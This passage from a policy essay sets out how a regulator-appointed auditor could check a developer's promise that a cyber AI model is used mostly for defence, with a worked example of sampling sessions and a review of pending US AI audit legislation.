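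Vetted users would then declare a purpose for each project, because if they had to give one with every prompt, they would just repeat the same sentence. Police who searched licence-plate camera records often entered only "investigation", from which auditors could learn almost nothing. A useful declaration includes details an outsider can check, such as the software the user wants to test, who owns it and who gave permission.

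The developer would log the account, date, project and model version for each session. The New Orleans police, by contrast, kept no record of their live facial recognition alerts. The developer could also protect the log by publishing hashes of it, as Anthropic does with its list of software flaws.

The text of the sessions needs more protection than the log entries. Shen and colleagues quote World Economic Forum guidelines that recommend a log with different levels of access for different readers. Here, the public could see totals, the regulator could see entries and the auditor could read a few sessions in full. Customers with zero-retention agreements could accept sampling as a condition of using the model. If they refuse, the auditor should report their share of use as unchecked.

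The auditor has to choose which sessions to read, at random, from the whole log. New York's police, by contrast, gave their inspector general drone records from only one bureau. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between outside auditors, who may lack access to critical data, and a company's own auditors, who may have a conflict of interest. An outside auditor with a legal right to the full log would avoid both problems.

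Payment can also create a conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, but the developer would still pay for the audit. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. A regulator could collect a fee from developers and choose the auditor itself.

Even a perfect sample of the log can't reveal use that was never logged. New Orleans police, for example, left their use of a private camera network out of their reports. AI use also leaves a second record, because every session uses computing power and somebody usually pays for it. The auditor could compare the log with invoices, server records and the sales of cloud companies that offer the same model. The audit should also cover use by the developer's own staff. Under SB 53, large developers send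 the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

To measure benefit, the auditor needs a comparison group. Chicago lost its comparison group when its police introduced their risk list across the whole city at once. If more organisations apply than the developer can admit, a lottery could decide who goes first. Suppose 40 water utilities apply. An outside team tests all their networks, then 20 utilities get the model immediately and the other 20 wait three months. If, at the end of those three months, the first group has fixed 70% of the flaws the team found and the waiting group has fixed 55%, the model's estimated benefit is 15 percentage points.

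With only 20 utilities in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial could also understate the benefit. If the first group finds a flaw in software that all 40 utilities use, the resulting patch protects the waiting group too.

The developer should agree to a review date before release. Chicago's police used four later versions of their list without any evaluation. For a cyber model, the first review should come after about three months, since open-weight models may match it within six or seven months. A second review after a year could assess the benefits, which take longer to appear.

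The filing should also state what will happen if the developer misses its target. New York's police could reject many of their inspector general's recommendations, and Kim and colleagues write that AI audits rarely hold organisations accountable. For example, a developer that misses its target might have to stop taking new customers until the next review, while one that hides use might lose permission to run the programme.

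### An invented audit of a cyber model

Suppose the developer promises that 90% of sessions will be defensive, and 300 vetted organisations run 200,000 sessions in the first three months. The auditor draws 400 sessions at random. Two readers classify each one without seeing whether it led to a fix. (All the figures are invented.)

The readers classify 312 sessions as defensive, including one in which a utility tests its own remote-access software. Another 28 fall outside the promise, and 60 are unclear. In one unclear session, a user asks the model to prove that a flaw in a common router is exploitable, but nothing in the session shows whose router it is.

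| Treatment of the 60 unclear sessions | Calculation | Defensive share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None count as defensive | 312 / 400 | 78% |
| Left out | 312 / 340 | 92% |
| All count as defensive | 372 / 400 | 93% |

At 95% confidence, the sampling error on the 78% is

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400) ≈ 0.041,

or about four percentage points. The gap between 78% and 93% is 15 points. Reading 4,000 sessions instead of 400 would cut the sampling error to about 1.3 points, but would probably leave the gap much the same, because about 15% of the larger sample would be unclear as well. The auditor's time is better spent on finding out what the 60 sessions were for.

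The developer would probably prefer to leave these 60 out and report 92%, but their purposes may differ from those of the rest, as with vague entries in a police log. Someone planning a break-in has good reason not to mention who owns the target, but professional security testers also leave out names to protect their clients. For the promise to hold in this sample, 48 of the 60 would have to be defensive.

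The auditor checks the declared projects and asks the customers for proof of permission. This settles 45 cases, of which 30 are defensive and 15 fall outside the promise. The defensive share is now between 85.5% and 89.25%, depending on the 15 cases still unresolved. Both figures are below 90%, but the sampling error is about three points, so the true share could still be above 90%.

The evidence doesn't show that the developer kept its promise, but it also falls slightly short of showing that the developer broke it. Whether the developer has failed therefore depends on whether it or the regulator has the burden of proof. The filing should specify this in advance, because afterwards each side will know which rule favors it.

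The auditor should also examine the 28 sessions that were outside the promise from the start. Suppose 20 were ordinary programming, six were fraud checks at banks and two were attempts to break into somebody else's system. At a rate of two in 400, there would be about 1,000 such attempts among the 200,000 sessions, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 3,600. The auditor should report suspected attacks separately, because a developer could miss its target over harmless uses such as repairing websites, and could also meet it while a few customers broke into hospitals.

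One heavy user can also distort the result. If a single company's automatic scanner produced 60,000 of the sessions, all defensive, then an overall defensive share of 78% would mean only 69% among everyone else. The auditor should therefore also report the share by customer.

The auditor would have fewer organisations to ask for permission if they picked 20 customers and read 20 sessions from each. But sessions from the same customer tend to be alike, so these 400 sessions would contain less information than 400 chosen independently, and the sampling error could easily double.

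### Objections to auditing AI use

A session with a cyber model may contain a hospital's code and a description of how to break into the hospital's systems. An auditor who keeps hundreds of these sessions would attract hackers. The auditor can reduce this risk by reading the sessions on the developer's premises, taking no copies and, where possible, waiting until the hospital has fixed the flaw. The hypothetical audit covers only 0.2% of sessions, and vetted organisations can agree to being audited in their contracts.

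Ordinary chatbot users have signed no such contract, so an auditor should rely mainly on grouped summaries or on conversations that users choose to donate, an option Stein and colleagues mention.

Developers may also object that the logs reveal trade secrets, such as who their customers are and which products sell. SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. An audit could work similarly, with the auditor seeing everything and the public only the result. But Stein and colleagues warn that in other industries, full confidentiality has sometimes led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. The defensive share, the number of unclear sessions and the verdict should therefore be public, even if customers' names are not.

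Once customers know that declaring a defensive purpose gets them access, some will declare one whatever they plan to do. Shen and colleagues note more generally that an adversary can game a known set of monitoring metrics. The auditor therefore checks the declaration against the session and the evidence of permission. A false declaration also gives the developer a clear reason to close the account, as when a user declares a test of company software and then scans a stranger's network.

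Developers can also game the number. They could offer free automatic scans, which would add thousands of defensive sessions, but an auditor would see this by calculating the share by customer. They could also turn away security testers whose legitimate work looks ambiguous. That is harder to detect because the rejected testers never appear in the log, so the auditor would also need to sample rejected applications.

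Reading the sessions would cost $80,000 if two readers each spent half an hour on every session, for a total of 400 hours at $200 an hour. That is less than 0.1% of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered for its cyber programme. The real cost would be higher, because an AI agent's session can run for hours, and the follow-up and the benefit trial would probably cost more than the reading. A regulator could limit the full audit to large companies, as SB 53 already limits its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

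Some of the best uses may be ones nobody foresaw. A regulator shouldn't punish Anthropic, for example, because a bank used its cyber model to help stop a fraud. The auditor can count such a use as outside the promise without calling it wrong, and the developer can add it to the promise for the next period. The figures for the first period shouldn't change, because otherwise a developer could wait to see what its customers did and then claim to have promised it.

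The hardest problem is that no regulator can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a provisional order or 90 days on a final one. A suspension could stop a company from offering the model on its servers, but it could not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

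The audit therefore has to come before the developer publishes the model's weights, because publication can't be undone. A developer could release the model to vetted users, wait for the first review, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. The July bill would create a checkpoint, because it treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The developer would then need a new transparency report, including intended uses. But if a developer publishes the weights on the first day, a regulator can only examine the promise beforehand and rely on surveys and incident reports afterwards.

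### Who supports outside access, and who objects?

In one of the more specific proposals, Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask AI companies how many people use their systems, in which industries and regions, and for what purposes, such as therapy or screening CVs. They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of how people use drugs. An auditor could calculate each purpose's share of use from the companies' answers.

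Governments could start by asking companies to volunteer the figures, but Stein and colleagues expect that companies on good terms with officials would supply the most, which would bias the data. A law could make disclosure compulsory. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the national statistics office require businesses to fill in surveys. Stein and colleagues accept that a breakdown by purpose could reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

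Kim and colleagues want outside reviewers to examine both an AI system's results and how an organisation builds and runs it. They tried their method on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. Both tools are much narrower than a frontier model, so the trial is only early evidence that the method could work for one.

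OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit bill, but trade groups criticised it over liability, standards and its effects on open-source work (Particle News, *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*). The concern about standards is reasonable. Kim and colleagues describe the training and accreditation of AI auditors as still at an early stage, and two competent auditors might well disagree about what counts as defensive use.

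MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has also endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard. OpenAI still might not accept an audit of promised uses, because the auditor would have much more need to read customers' sessions than one who checks safety procedures. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers was voluntary, and the company could set the terms.

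The dispute over the federal bills has been partly about state powers. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed that draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the override and strengthened the audits, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, praised the changes but asked for further improvements.

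Senators disagree mainly over who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, has said that any deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.
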